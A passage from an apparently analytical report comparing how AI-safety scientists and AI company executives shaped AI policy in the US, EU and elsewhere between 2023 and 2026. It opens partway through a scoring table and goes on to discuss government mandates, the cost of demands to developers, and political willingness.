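| | Executives | Strong: seven of the science council's first 13 seats | Some: the council got the job of reviewing AI risk | Cannot tell: Trump's task force asked for that review only in October 2026 | Cannot tell: no new law, but export controls on Anthropic |
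| Autumn 2026 | Outsiders | Some: one Republican senator came to hear Hinton | Some: Sanders adopted their demands | Some: his bill resembles their letters | None: nothing passed |
| | Executives | Strong: Trump and the Security Council received them | Some: Amodei's essay drew replies within a day | Some: the White House accord resembles his proposal | None: the accord is voluntary |

Executives score "strong" on access in six cases and outsiders in four. On text, outsiders score "strong" in four cases and executives in one. The only "strong" score on outcome is for industry groups, which got a yearly audit requirement removed from a California law.

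Outsiders' advantage over executives in shaping text is probably smaller than it looks. The eight cases are not a random sample, and several are worth studying because outsiders drafted the text. "Cannot tell" also appears nine times for executives and four times for outsiders. Scientists mostly make their requests in public letters and reports, whereas much corporate lobbying happens in private, so executives may have had real influence in some of those nine entries.

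Some scores could also change soon. By July 2026, NIST was seeking candidates for the national AI advisory committee that had appeared to lapse the year before, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). New appointments could restore one of the places academics lost in Washington.

### Mandates, costs and willing governments

Outsiders had the most effect on a policy text when a government had asked for their help. Officials had commissioned the work in three of the outsiders' four strong cases, and in the fourth NTIA had invited public comments. Public letters often got a subject discussed but rarely supplied a rule's wording.

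Two cases involving Bengio make it possible to compare the same expert with and without a government mandate. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that Bengio had supported in a letter. That same month, the EU's drafting process began with Bengio chairing one of the groups, and most of the large developers eventually signed the result. The EU task was easier, though, because the EU had already passed its law and needed someone to fill in the details, while Newsom still had to decide whether to have a law at all. Governments tend to grant mandates once they have decided to act, so a mandate is partly a sign that they were already willing.

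Demands were also less likely to succeed the more burdensome they were for developers. Governments required incident reports and published safety plans, which leading companies could produce without much trouble. Europe kept outside testing, with exceptions, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, but California dropped its audit requirement. No American law required licences, compulsory shutdown mechanisms or a pause. EPA commenters similarly found it easier to get a sentence clarified than a policy changed.

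Executives lost their most demanding requests too. Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman asked for in 2023, and Trump signed an accord without the limit on the pace of progress that Amodei wanted. These cases suggest that opposition from developers is not the only reason demanding rules fail. Such rules also make work for governments, which have to hire inspectors, defend lawsuits and explain themselves if companies move abroad, so politicians may have their own reasons to refuse them.

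A government's willingness to listen seems to explain an expert's influence better than the expert's standing does. Within three years, Britain commissioned Bengio's report, the United States declined to back its second edition, and Canada appointed him to a national council. His reputation can't have differed enough between Canada and the United States to explain their responses. The United States also flatly rejected the red-lines proposal, even though Hinton, a Nobel laureate, supported it. Executives faced the same problem when Trump dismissed Amodei's warning within two days.

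Reputation still affects which scientists get prominent roles. Governments gave the most prominent ones to people like Bengio and Li, who were famous before politicians sought their advice. A less well-known scientist with the same opinions would probably have remained one of the reviewers. A government's willingness can also change. Newsom, for example, signed a milder bill after asking for advice that made signing easier. It is hard to separate an expert's influence from a politician's prior opinion, because politicians seldom record what they thought before meeting the expert.
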